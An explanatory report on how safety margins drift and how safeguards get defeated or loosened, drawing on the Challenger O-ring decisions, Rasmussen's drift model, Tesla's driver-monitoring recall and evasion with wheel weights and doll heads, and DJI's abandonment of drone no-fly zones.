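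A fairly simple experiment could test whether a safe troubleshooting mode makes workers less likely to defeat interlocks. A factory with 20 identical machines could add the mode to ten of them and leave the rest unchanged. For a year, the control systems would record each fault that a worker can clear only by opening the door, and whether the switch registered the door as open. A cleared fault with no recorded opening would point to a defeated interlock.

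## How do small departures from a safety limit become normal?

Saving time explains why a worker first bypasses a guard. It doesn't explain as well why the bypass is still there a year later, when new staff learn it as the usual way to run the machine. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) uses the term *normalization of deviance* for the process in which people depart from a rule or design limit, see no harm follow, and after enough repetitions come to accept the departure. She developed the idea from the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers and managers made those decisions over several years, in writing and with test data in front of them.

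### The O-ring decisions

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked from a joint in a booster rocket because the rubber O-rings did not seal it. Each joint had a primary ring and a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported later that year, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. Any damage to them was therefore outside the design.

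| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion on a primary ring | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints on one flight | Calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches, and flew on because a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had sealed in the laboratory |
| January 1985 | Hot gas past primary rings after the coldest launch so far (53°F, or 12°C) | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
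| June 1985 | A primary ring that had never sealed, with 0.171 inches of erosion, and a damaged secondary ring | NASA imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for every later flight |

The 1984 decision relied on a margin of about 5%, but a year later a ring lost almost twice the supposed maximum. NASA's explanation was that the calculation assumed the ring sealed, and this one had not, because a low-pressure leak test had missed the fault. The remedy was to test at higher pressure, although both organisations knew that this blew holes in the protective putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. As the test pressure on the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% to 88%.

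The ring that never sealed was in a nozzle joint, but NASA used the same kind of analysis to justify flying with damage in the joints between the booster's segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, saw that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was also suspect for the segment joints, the type that failed on Challenger.

### Conformity or rule-breaking?

The commission's report described managers who broke their own rules to keep to a launch schedule. Vaughan began her research expecting to write about misconduct, and chose the three most controversial apparent violations to study closely. In the thirteenth month she found that all three had followed NASA's rules.

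The waivers are her best example. Members of the commission took "waive" to mean "ignore". At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review before launch, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception made after engineers had done that review. The phrase "acceptable risk" on the booster charts shocked the commission, but it was also on the charts for other shuttle parts. NASA's procedures required engineers to decide before each launch whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

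Vaughan reconstructed the decisions about the shuttle's boosters from 1977 to 1985 and found the same five steps repeated. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, acknowledged it officially, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. Once it had returned safely, the accepted damage became the standard for judging the next case. Each newly accepted level of damage was only a small change from the last, but the total departure from the original expectation of no damage was large, and the procedure did not require anyone to compare the two.

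Reviewers above the project did not stop this. Vaughan's *System Effects*, a later comparison of Challenger with the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, describes the warnings as mixed (a damaged flight, then a few clean ones), weak (damage from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur) or so frequent that they became routine. The reviewers also depended on the project's own engineers for their information. A day-long argument had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time it reached the top review.

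The accepted cases also made it harder to return to a stricter limit. On the night before the launch, with very cold weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying, the first time the company had done so. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an account by an aviation safety consultancy, points out that they had to argue from the same data they had previously used to support launches. NASA's managers challenged the inconsistency, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation without their engineers' agreement.

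Vaughan concluded that "it was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster". She is persuasive about the waivers, but parts of the record fit her conclusion less well. NASA's rules required the booster project to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the commission found that the upper levels apparently didn't know about the O-ring constraint. Five days before the launch, staff marked the O-ring problem as closed although nobody had fixed it, so the constraint did not come up in Challenger's final review. Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager who had imposed the constraint, called the closure an error. Thiokol had proposed it, and when the commission asked its engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

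Some insiders were more alarmed than Vaughan's account suggests. She reads the word "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo by the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly as a routine category in NASA's paperwork. But Boisjoly also wrote in that memo of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. When Vaughan sent him her manuscript, he told her, "You make us sound like puppets."

### Pressure towards an unseen boundary

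Vaughan explains one organisation, NASA, in depth, while *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) offers a general model that should also apply to a machine shop. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, pictures daily work as movement within three boundaries. Crossing the first makes the firm fail economically, crossing the second demands more work than people will accept, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe.

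People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to Brownian motion, the random jostling of tiny particles. These variations would have no overall direction on their own, but managers push for lower cost and workers look for less effort. Both pressures move work away from the boundaries of economic failure and unacceptable workload, and therefore towards the boundary of safe performance.

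People notice cost and effort every day, but they usually can't see the safety boundary. Hazardous systems have several layers of protection, so when somebody breaches one, the others still hold and nothing happens. How close one person is to an accident therefore depends on what other people have done to the other layers. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, where the people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and schedule had each made decisions that saved time or money in their own area. Similarly, an operator might raise a robot's speed, expecting the safety filter to catch any problem, while the integrator reduces the filter's clearance, expecting the robot to run slowly.

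Rasmussen doubts that wider margins are the answer, because people adapt to them. He also thinks safety campaigns work only as long as they continue. He would rather make the boundary visible and let people learn to work near it. He suggests this may be safer than demanding excessive margins, which tend to deteriorate unpredictably under pressure. This is a serious argument against very strict safety filters, but it suits dangers that people can practise with, such as a skidding car. An operator who adjusts a filter gets no practice with a misbehaving planner, and so can't see the boundary that matters most.

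Scott Snook, a US Army officer, described a related process after two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. The Princeton University Press page for his book, *Friendly Fire*, defines his term *practical drift* as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Leemann (2011), in *Catch the Invisible Drift*, presents it as something that can happen in any workplace. In Snook's kind of drift, the written rule stays the same, so an inspector can compare it with what people do. At NASA, the accepted standard changed along with the practice. Similarly, approving a smaller clearance for a robot's safety filter changes the rule itself, while taping a safety switch breaks a rule that is still in force.

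### What an uneventful year proves

Suppose one bypass in 100,000 injures the worker. A worker who bypasses a guard 30 times a shift, over 220 shifts a year, does it 6,600 times. The chance of getting through the year without an injury is (1 − 1/100,000)^6,600, or about 94%, so almost all such workers can truthfully say they have done it thousands of times without being hurt.

A plant with 50 of these workers has 330,000 bypasses a year and should expect about three injuries, with less than a 4% chance of having none. So the workers and the plant's safety officer can hold opposite views of the practice, each based on their own experience.

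The worker learns little about the risk from a year without an injury. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, if something has not happened in *n* independent tries, one can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n*. After 6,600 bypasses without an injury, the risk per bypass could still be as high as 1 in 2,200, or 45 times the true figure in this example. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 bypasses without an injury, or 45 years of one worker's shifts. The worker also wouldn't notice if the risk doubled, because the chance of an injury-free year would fall only from 94% to 88%.

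Before Challenger, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing one. By the same rule, that record could not exclude a risk of 1 in 8 per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, put the chance of failure at around 1%, and a shuttle that dangerous would complete 24 flights safely 79% of the time. In an appendix to the commission's report, he compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next is safe. Vaughan rejects the comparison because the engineers also relied on analysis and tests. They did, but she also says that the successful flights helped to convince them.

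The rule of thumb assumes that the next try resembles the earlier ones. On the morning of the launch the joint was at about 31°F (−1°C), 22 degrees Fahrenheit colder than on any previous flight. The commission found that the joints between segments had heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The night before the launch, managers had compared only the flights with damage, which showed no pattern with temperature. For a robot, the comparable change in conditions might be the first time somebody manipulates the planner.

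### Drift measured as it happened

Researchers usually study drift after an accident, but doctors at the Percy military teaching hospital in France recorded it over a year. In 2004 the chief anaesthetist began requiring anaesthetists to write the planned drugs and the method of keeping the airway open in the patient's file the day before surgery. Two doctors on the ward secretly checked the files of 717 patients before the requirement, just after it, and six and twelve months later, and gave no reminders.

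On average, staff recorded 62% of the items before the rule and 78% just after it. The figure held up fairly well at six months but dropped sharply in the second half of the year, and for the drugs that start the anaesthesia it ended almost where it had begun. Compliance was worse for unscheduled operations and, by the end of the year, for Monday operations, for which a single anaesthetist had to see all the patients on Sunday while covering emergencies. Of the four doctors the researchers followed individually, one never adopted the rule and only one of the other three kept following it.

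This decline in compliance fits Rasmussen's idea that workload pushes people away from a rule when departures have no visible consequences. But the study covered only one ward, and the rule concerned paperwork. The researchers linked none of the recorded adverse events to non-compliance, and the staff returned to their old habits rather than to anything more dangerous. The year shows that compliance with a new rule can fall quickly when nobody checks it, but not that people depart further and further from a rule until an accident happens.

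### The case against drift theories

The biggest weakness is that researchers choose their cases after a disaster. Vaughan accuses the commission of hindsight, noting that of the 15 working engineers who took part in the discussion, it called only the seven who had opposed the launch. But she also chose Challenger because it ended badly. NASA put more than 700 shuttle parts in the same danger category as the booster joints, and it accepted anomalies in other parts throughout the programme. Most of those decisions did not destroy a shuttle. A theory is of limited use to a safety manager if it can identify the fatal decision only afterwards.

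Before the loss of Columbia, NASA had come to accept foam striking the shuttle much as it had accepted O-ring erosion. This fits Vaughan's theory but does not independently confirm it, because she joined the staff of the Columbia inquiry and wrote a chapter of its report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited*. She has since studied air traffic control, which a biographical note in Vaughan (2024) calls her "negative case" because controllers mostly get things right. The theory needs this kind of comparison, but this is a single case, and she knew the outcome before she studied it.

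The theory is hard to test in advance because nobody can measure the distance to Rasmussen's boundary. An accident shows that somebody crossed it, but a year without accidents is possible both near it and far from it. Asking people doesn't solve this. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a study of community pharmacies, relied on staff to report their own violations and acknowledges that people may break a rule unknowingly when they follow the local norm. Counting violations can mislead too. *Violations and migrations in health care* (Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues, 2006) argues that violations may even be a sign of high safety, since people can only violate constraints that exist.

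Some departures are improvements, because the first limit on a new machine is often a cautious guess, and its users learn things its designers didn't know.

### Telling a justified reduction from erosion

A justified reduction in a safety margin has a stated reason, new evidence about the rare events the margin protects against, and a named person who decides. Suppose a warehouse wants to let its robots come within 35 centimetres of people instead of 50. The change would be justified if a new camera measured distance more accurately, including in tests with poor light and people stepping out from behind shelves, and an engineer signed the change. Six months of false alarms and no collisions would be evidence only about ordinary days, so a reduction made for that reason would be an unjustified erosion of the margin even if an engineer signed it.

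NASA would have passed most of this test. Its engineers wrote down their reasons at every step, and a named manager, Mulloy, waived the constraint, although the upper levels of NASA apparently didn't know it existed. The engineers also had new evidence from later hot-gas tests, which suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. But they had no evidence that the joint would hold in severe cold, and Thiokol's 1985 bench tests suggested that it might not. In those tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened, while a ring at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

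The evidence requirement therefore has to be the main safeguard, and a test team can meet it for a safety filter without waiting for accidents. The team can make the planner command dangerous motions on purpose and count how often the filter stops them at the smaller clearance. If the filter stops all 300 in a realistic and varied set, the rule of thumb gives an upper limit of about 1% on its failure rate for commands of that kind. The team should compare this result with those at both the current and the original clearance, because five successive 10% reductions cut the clearance by about 41%.

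## How did drivers get around attention monitoring, and what did Tesla's 2023 recall change?

Some cars can steer and brake by themselves but still need the driver to watch the road, so they check whether the driver is paying attention. This check is more like a robot's safety filter than a factory door is, because it is software with numerical settings that the manufacturer can change remotely in millions of cars. Tesla drivers have defeated the check, and Tesla has loosened it. Both are unusually well documented because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, investigated Tesla for more than two years and published much of its analysis.

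Tesla has two such systems. *Autopilot* keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car in front. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, or FSD, also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals. Both are Level 2 on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, so the driver has to supervise constantly. Tesla has said that both require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

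### What the car measures instead of attention

A car can't measure attention, so it measures something that usually accompanies it. For years Autopilot relied mainly on *steering torque*, the turning force a hand exerts on the wheel. If the sensor detects no force for a while, the car shows a reminder, then gives stronger warnings, and eventually slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot.

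Steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention. An attentive driver with a relaxed grip may exert too little force and get a warning, while a daydreaming driver may exert enough. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Fortune (2022) that it is easy to have a hand on the wheel and be completely disengaged from driving. The sensor also can't distinguish a hand from an object that exerts the same force.

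Accessory makers took advantage of this by selling steering wheel weights. In June 2018 NHTSA sent a cease-and-desist letter to end US sales of one of them, the Autopilot Buddy. The letter applied only to that product, and the sensor stayed the same.

A camera facing the driver is an improvement because it can track the face and eyes. *Tesla driver caught asleep at 100 km/h* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the cabin camera has been the main monitor for FSD since version 12.4 in 2024. But according to Tesla's manual, the monitoring is inactive in poor light, when something covers the camera, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. The software can also mistake something else for an attentive face. Even a perfect camera would show only where the eyes are pointing. The engineering professor Missy Cummings says in *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes* (Krisher,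 2024) that a driver can watch the road and still be "a million miles away".

### What the crash investigation found

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it moved to a deeper stage called an engineering analysis (EA22002). The closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly on. Investigators set aside 489 of these, for example because the other vehicle was at fault or there was too little data.

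The other 467 crashes killed 14 people and injured 54. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In 145, the car lost its grip, for instance on a wet road. In the remaining 111, the driver had apparently turned off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on, and the car drifted off the road.

The frontal crashes are the most informative about attention, because NHTSA could often work out how much time the driver had to react. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives this time for 109 of them. In 59, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those, at least ten seconds before. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

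These drivers were meeting Tesla's criteria for engagement when they crashed. NHTSA doesn't report how many had used a weight or another device, but the check was weak enough that drivers could pass it without one, even when they weren't watching the road.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a weak driver engagement system with permissive operating capabilities, and called the result a "critical safety gap". It compared Autopilot with similar systems from other manufacturers and found Tesla to be an outlier. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and stopped steering if they persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much, whereas competitors used words such as "assist".

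The analysis doesn't show that Autopilot crashes more often than other systems or unassisted drivers. It has no comparison group of drivers without Autopilot, some of whom also brake late. It also has no reliable crash rate, because Tesla's cars mostly report a crash automatically only if it sets off the airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police. The crash rates Tesla publishes also typically leave out crashes that don't set off these devices.

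### What drivers learn from reminders

Crash records don't show how drivers behave day to day. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has studied this by lending people cars and recording them for about a month.

An early study looked at Volvo's Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from traffic. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers became more than twice as likely to seem disengaged over a month with the system. By then, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

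A later Volvo study, with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed 29 volunteers in three groups for four weeks. Drivers were much more likely to check a phone or eat while using Pilot Assist than while driving unassisted. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that the third group was distracted for more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist, throughout the month. Malay Mail (2024) applies this figure to all 29 volunteers, apparently by mistake.

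The groups had different versions of the software, but the lead researcher, Ian Reagan, couldn't say whether this explained the differences between them. The study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggests that the third group's results may also reflect how much they drove on the kind of road where the system works well. That fits normalization of deviance, since a driver who glances away on an easy motorway usually comes to no harm. Road type may also explain part of the contrast with manual driving, if people used Pilot Assist mostly on easy roads, where looking away is more tempting anyway.

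In the Tesla study, fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month. According to Fast Company Middle East, they covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. The drivers responded to the warnings in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel.

The warnings did not reliably show whether drivers had their hands on the wheel. Quartz reports that in roughly half of cases the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose 26%, while the rate of escalations to stronger warnings fell 64%. Only 16 warnings in the study ended in a lockout.

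Escalations more likely fell because drivers learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to nudge the wheel than because they became more attentive. If drivers had become more attentive, initial reminders would probably have fallen too, but they rose. As the month went on, drivers also took their hands off the wheel sooner after a warning stopped. IIHS president David Harkey said that people trained to think that attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that.

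Fourteen drivers are too few for precise percentages, and they used a 2020 car with torque-based monitoring. But the study does show that a safeguard can lose much of its value without tampering, since these drivers could satisfy the monitor by nudging the steering wheel and didn't need to attach a weight to it.

### The recall

On 12 December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla filed recall 23V838 for every car it had built with Autopilot, 2,031,220 vehicles in the United States. Tesla sent the remedy as a software update over the internet. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five parts of the remedy.

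| Problem | What Tesla changed |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't notice that they have turned off the automatic steering | New option to start Autopilot with a single pull, so that overriding the steering also turns off cruise control and slows the car noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and other traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | More monitoring just after it starts |
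| Drivers lose attention during the trip | One-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the cabin camera is available |
| Drivers miss the warnings | Larger warning text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

The suspension gave drivers a stronger reason to respond to warnings, but the IIHS drivers had already learned to respond within seconds. As NHTSA describes them, none of the five parts added a new way to measure attention. A driver who kept nudging the wheel on time could avoid most of the penalties.

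Tesla's filing accepted that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". But according to Electrek (2024), Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's finding that poor driver monitoring had led to the crashes. It still agreed to add warnings.

### The follow-up inquiry

NHTSA closed the engineering analysis on 25 April 2024 and the same day opened an inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the recall had worked.

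NHTSA still counted 20 crashes involving cars with the new software. Nine were frontal, six happened on slippery roads, and five happened after drivers accidentally overrode the steering. NHTSA's opening notice, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), records no injuries in these crashes.

NHTSA's test centre compared cars with and without the recall update while the cabin camera was obscured, and found no difference in when the warnings began. The recall therefore seemed not to have changed the timing of the first warning in the condition that drivers can most easily create.

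The single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off at any time, even while driving. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Krisher that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy" it could get away with.

Tesla had also changed the part of the remedy that increased monitoring just after Autopilot starts, adjusting its sensitivity and the length of time over which the software samples the driver's behaviour. NHTSA raised this under the heading "Remedy Permanence" and asked for the reasons. NHTSA didn't state whether the change made the check stricter or looser, so the change isn't proof that Tesla weakened its own recall. But it shows that a manufacturer can adjust a safety remedy within months, without the owner doing anything.

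The 20 crashes may even be an improvement. They come to four or five a month between the recall and late April 2024, compared with about 17 a month in roughly the year to August 2023, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types. However, the count of 20 was preliminary, some reports may have arrived later, and not every car received the update at once. A fair comparison needs the distance driven with and without the new software, which NHTSA asked Tesla to provide.

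NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result by December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the inquiry. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 vehicles, or 98.8% of the total, as remedied by January 2026. This figure presumably counts cars that received the software update, so it doesn't show how many owners turned on the single-pull option.

The inquiry also excludes FSD. The earlier investigation had set aside 75 crashes involving a test version of FSD. Two newer federal investigations do cover FSD, but they focus on traffic violations and how well the system handles poor visibility, rather than on whether the driver is awake.

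### Doll heads and sleeping drivers

That omission matters because most of the evasion reported in 2026 involves FSD. In June, InsideEVs' *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving* described tiny plastic heads sold in China as "travel companions" for Tesla owners, some of them resembling celebrities such as Dwayne Johnson. The software registers the doll as a driver who never looks away, just as the torque sensor registered a weight as a hand on the wheel.

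In July, a family on the Trans-Canada Highway in British Columbia filmed a Tesla driver who appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h, with two sleeping children in the car. Lambert blames the monitoring failure on the driver's large sunglasses, an inference from the video that fits what the manual says about hidden eyes. In November, Ontario police stopped a driver in Ottawa who had closed eyes and no hands on the wheel, and fined the driver 490 Canadian dollars (Fadilpasic, 2026, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*).

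*Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) collects clips that owners published of themselves sleeping, playing video games and working on laptops at the wheel. One driver boasted of beating the eye-tracking camera.

NBC News found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, cited the videos in a September letter to the transportation secretary. He asked whether NHTSA had tested the camera with drivers who wear sunglasses or hats, and what findings would lead it to demand a recall.

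The videos show that the monitoring can fail long enough for a driver to sleep, but not how often this happens. Some clips may be staged for attention, and most people who fall asleep at the wheel don't film it. With millions of cars on the road, 43 videos could represent a few reckless drivers or a small part of a common habit. Tesla is best placed to know, since its cars record warnings and suspensions.

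### What Tesla loosened

While drivers were finding ways around attention monitoring, Tesla was making it less strict in FSD. According to Shop4Tesla, an accessory seller, version 13.2.9 introduced a short grace period before warnings, and Tesla planned to relax the monitoring further in version 14.

At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, chief executive Elon Musk called the car "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road" and said that Tesla would allow drivers to text within a month or two, after looking closely at the safety statistics. On 4 December, an owner asked whether software version 14.2.1 allowed texting while driving. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, points out that texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state, and that the Model Y manual still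 told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot.

The software seems to have matched Musk's description. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Tells Tesla Owners To Text And Drive* reports that the owner who asked the question had received no warning while looking at a phone. Teslarati's *We tested Tesla Full Self-Driving's ability to let you text and drive* (2025) found that the car allowed phone use without reminders in some conditions but prompted the driver to focus on the road in heavy traffic. This was an informal test by a website that covers Tesla, but it suggests that Tesla had made the strictness of the check depend on traffic.

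Musk defended the change on safety grounds. According to EVANNEX's *Tesla might allow 'text and drive' while using FSD*, he said that drivers were already turning FSD off to text and then turning it back on, and that this was less safe than texting with it on. The German insurers made a similar argument about machines, that a safeguard which gets in the way gives people a reason to defeat it.

That claim may be true of drivers who already text, but permission could also lead others to start. Even if texting with FSD on were half as dangerous as texting with it off, allowing it would increase the total danger if people then texted more than twice as much. The comparison with machines is also weaker than it looks, because a machinist who opens a door to clear a jam is doing necessary work that a better design could make safe, while texting is the distraction that the monitoring exists to prevent.

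Tesla also has a commercial reason to loosen monitoring. Musk described texting as what people really want to do, and Rogelberg notes that Musk's pay package includes a target of 10 million active FSD subscriptions. Tesla has repeatedly claimed that FSD is far safer than human driving, which would support less monitoring if it were well established. A June 2026 letter to NHTSA on the website of Senator Markey's office (2026) called the analysis behind those claims weak and misleading, citing a Reuters investigation.

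A 2025 software update also reportedly introduced the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD," according to *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), a press release from the congressman's office. The message could persuade a tired driver to keep going instead of stopping to rest, even though FSD needs a supervisor who is awake. Tesla could argue that a drowsy driver is safer with FSD steering than without it, and for the next minute or two that may well be right. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* argues that Tesla has designed the monitoring to keep the feature on, when it could have made the car pull over.

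### Defeat by drivers and loosening by the manufacturer

A driver who buys a doll head knows it is meant to fool the car. The doll head affects one vehicle, and a police officer can see it through the window. NHTSA can act against the seller, as it did with the wheel weight, and Tesla can improve the camera software.

When Tesla relaxes the monitoring in an update, the change reaches every car that installs it, including those of drivers who never wanted to evade the monitoring. These drivers may take the missing warnings as permission, especially when the chief executive has said much the same. An inspector would find a working camera and an unmodified car. The manual can stay as strict as before, so the car may no longer warn drivers about behavior the manual still forbids.

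The drivers in the IIHS study learned to pass a check that was weak from the start. They hadn't tampered with it, and Tesla hadn't loosened it. In practice it is hard to separate users' behaviour from the manufacturer's responsibility. NHTSA's position, as Fortune reported in 2022, is that a driver's misuse of the system "does not necessarily preclude a system defect". The recall followed that principle, since Tesla had to change its software because of what drivers foreseeably did with it.

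In its letter of May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for the number of hands-on-wheel warnings by month or week, with and without the recall software, along with the distance driven. These figures could help detect loosening. A sudden fall in warnings per mile after an update would be a reason to look closer, though it could mean either that drivers had become more attentive or that Tesla had relaxed the check. The test centre's method can separate the two. If engineers put the same inattentive behaviour in front of the car before and after each update, and the warning takes longer to appear after the update, the driver can't be the reason.

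## What happened to the built-in limits on consumer drones, bikes and road vehicles?

Tesla loosened its check on drivers but kept it. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, went further with its no-fly zones. Until 2024 its drones would not enter the airspace around places such as airports and prisons unless DJI had unlocked it. Now they only warn the pilot. DJI could drop the block because no regulator had required it. The law does require speed limiters on electric bikes and trucks, and it is owners, not manufacturers, who remove them.

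### How the no-fly zones worked

A consumer drone calculates its position from satellite signals. DJI's software compared that position with a map of forbidden zones, a technique called *geofencing* (Fortune, 2015). By default, the software stopped the drone from taking off inside a zone or flying into one.

DJI introduced its geofencing system in 2013, when there were few formal rules for drones. In 2015 it added temporary restrictions, such as those above forest fires, and let users with verified accounts unlock some zones themselves. To unlock other zones, pilots had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the request.

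The security expert Bruce Schneier thought no-fly zones programmed into drones would fail. *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones* (Schneier, 2015) compared them to copy protection on music and films, which people routinely break. One of his readers replied that the zones were there to keep ignorant users from breaking laws they had never heard of, not to stop malicious ones. Ten years later, DJI and its critics were still arguing over the same question.

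### The trade in modified drones

By 2017 drone pilots could pay to remove the built-in limits. According to VICE's *Drone Pilots Are Buying Russian Software*, a Russian business called Coptersafe sold modifications that lifted DJI's no-fly zones and, the business claimed, the height and speed limits. Its spokesperson praised DJI's work on safety but said that limits should follow local law. He had started the business after DJI's zones stopped his aerial video company from filming where local officials had authorised it to fly. His complaint resembles that of a machinist whose machine has no safe mode for a necessary job.

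DJI's head of European public policy answered that the safety systems were meant to help "the average responsible person" and that turning them off might also disable other functions and make the drone unpredictable.

The modifications often cost more than $200 per drone, until hackers copied Coptersafe's software and released it for free. DJI then withdrew the vulnerable versions of its own software and made drones that still had them update automatically when they connected to the internet, according to Neowin's *DJI updates its drones to defend against Russian software*. A manufacturer with this kind of remote access can restore a limit as quickly as it can loosen one, at least on drones that go online.

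Modified software has since spread much further in war. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* describes a replacement for DJI's software that adapts the company's drones for military use in Ukraine. By March 2025 Russian forces had installed it on almost 200,000 drones, according to SC Media's *Cyberattack compromises Russian war drone firmware developer*. An organised group can evidently replace a manufacturer's software at very large scale, though soldiers have stronger reasons to do so than civilian users.

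It is much less clear how many civilians modified their drones. According to Fox News' *Lawmakers concerned about Chinese drones in restricted spaces around Capitol*, an anonymous security contractor told Politico in 2022 that any DJI drone seen in Washington's restricted airspace "has been hacked or manipulated". But DJI also unlocked zones for approved users, so a sighting alone doesn't show that a drone was modified.

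### From a block to a warning

DJI made the change in stages, which DJI (2025) and a later notice by DJI (2025) set out.

| Date | Where DJI replaced the block with a warning |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany |
| June 2024 | Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg |
| January 2025 | United States (from 13 January) and the remaining EU countries |
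| November 2025 | All other markets, for consumer and enterprise drones |
| December 2025 onwards | Agricultural drones |

DJI planned to close its unlocking service in early 2026 because there would be nothing left to unlock. Since January 2026, its drones with an EU class label have relied in Europe only on the official maps of national aviation authorities, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness*. The law on where people may fly did not change. An American pilot near an airport still needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the drone no longer stops a pilot who hasn't asked for it.

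DJI argued that the operator is responsible. Adam Welsh, its head of global policy, pointed out in an interview summarised by DroneXL (2025) that a Cessna doesn't stop its pilot from entering restricted airspace either. But a Cessna pilot has a licence and many hours of training, while a hobbyist may be flying a drone for the first time.

Welsh also said that geofencing "was never going to stop a bad actor", and that no regulator had made it mandatory in a decade. American regulators had chosen other tools, such as automated flight approvals and *Remote ID*, a signal that works like a licence plate. His first point is true, but it isn't an argument against a limit designed for careless pilots. The lack of a mandate left DJI free to act, but has little bearing on whether it should have.

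The practical complaints are more persuasive. Welsh estimated that about half of US urban areas are in controlled airspace, so a roof inspector often needed separate approvals from the FAA and DJI. DJI acknowledged that its zones followed an international template for airports that did not always match the FAA's map. Wayne Baker, who handles DJI's work with public safety agencies, recalled a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, when there was no time to submit paperwork. DJI had no documented case in which such a delay led to a death.

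DJI could have fixed each of these problems more narrowly by correcting the map, accepting the FAA's approval as its own, and giving rescue services a standing exemption. These fixes would have cost money, since DJI had staff processing requests around the clock, although the company said that saving money was not a primary reason for the change.

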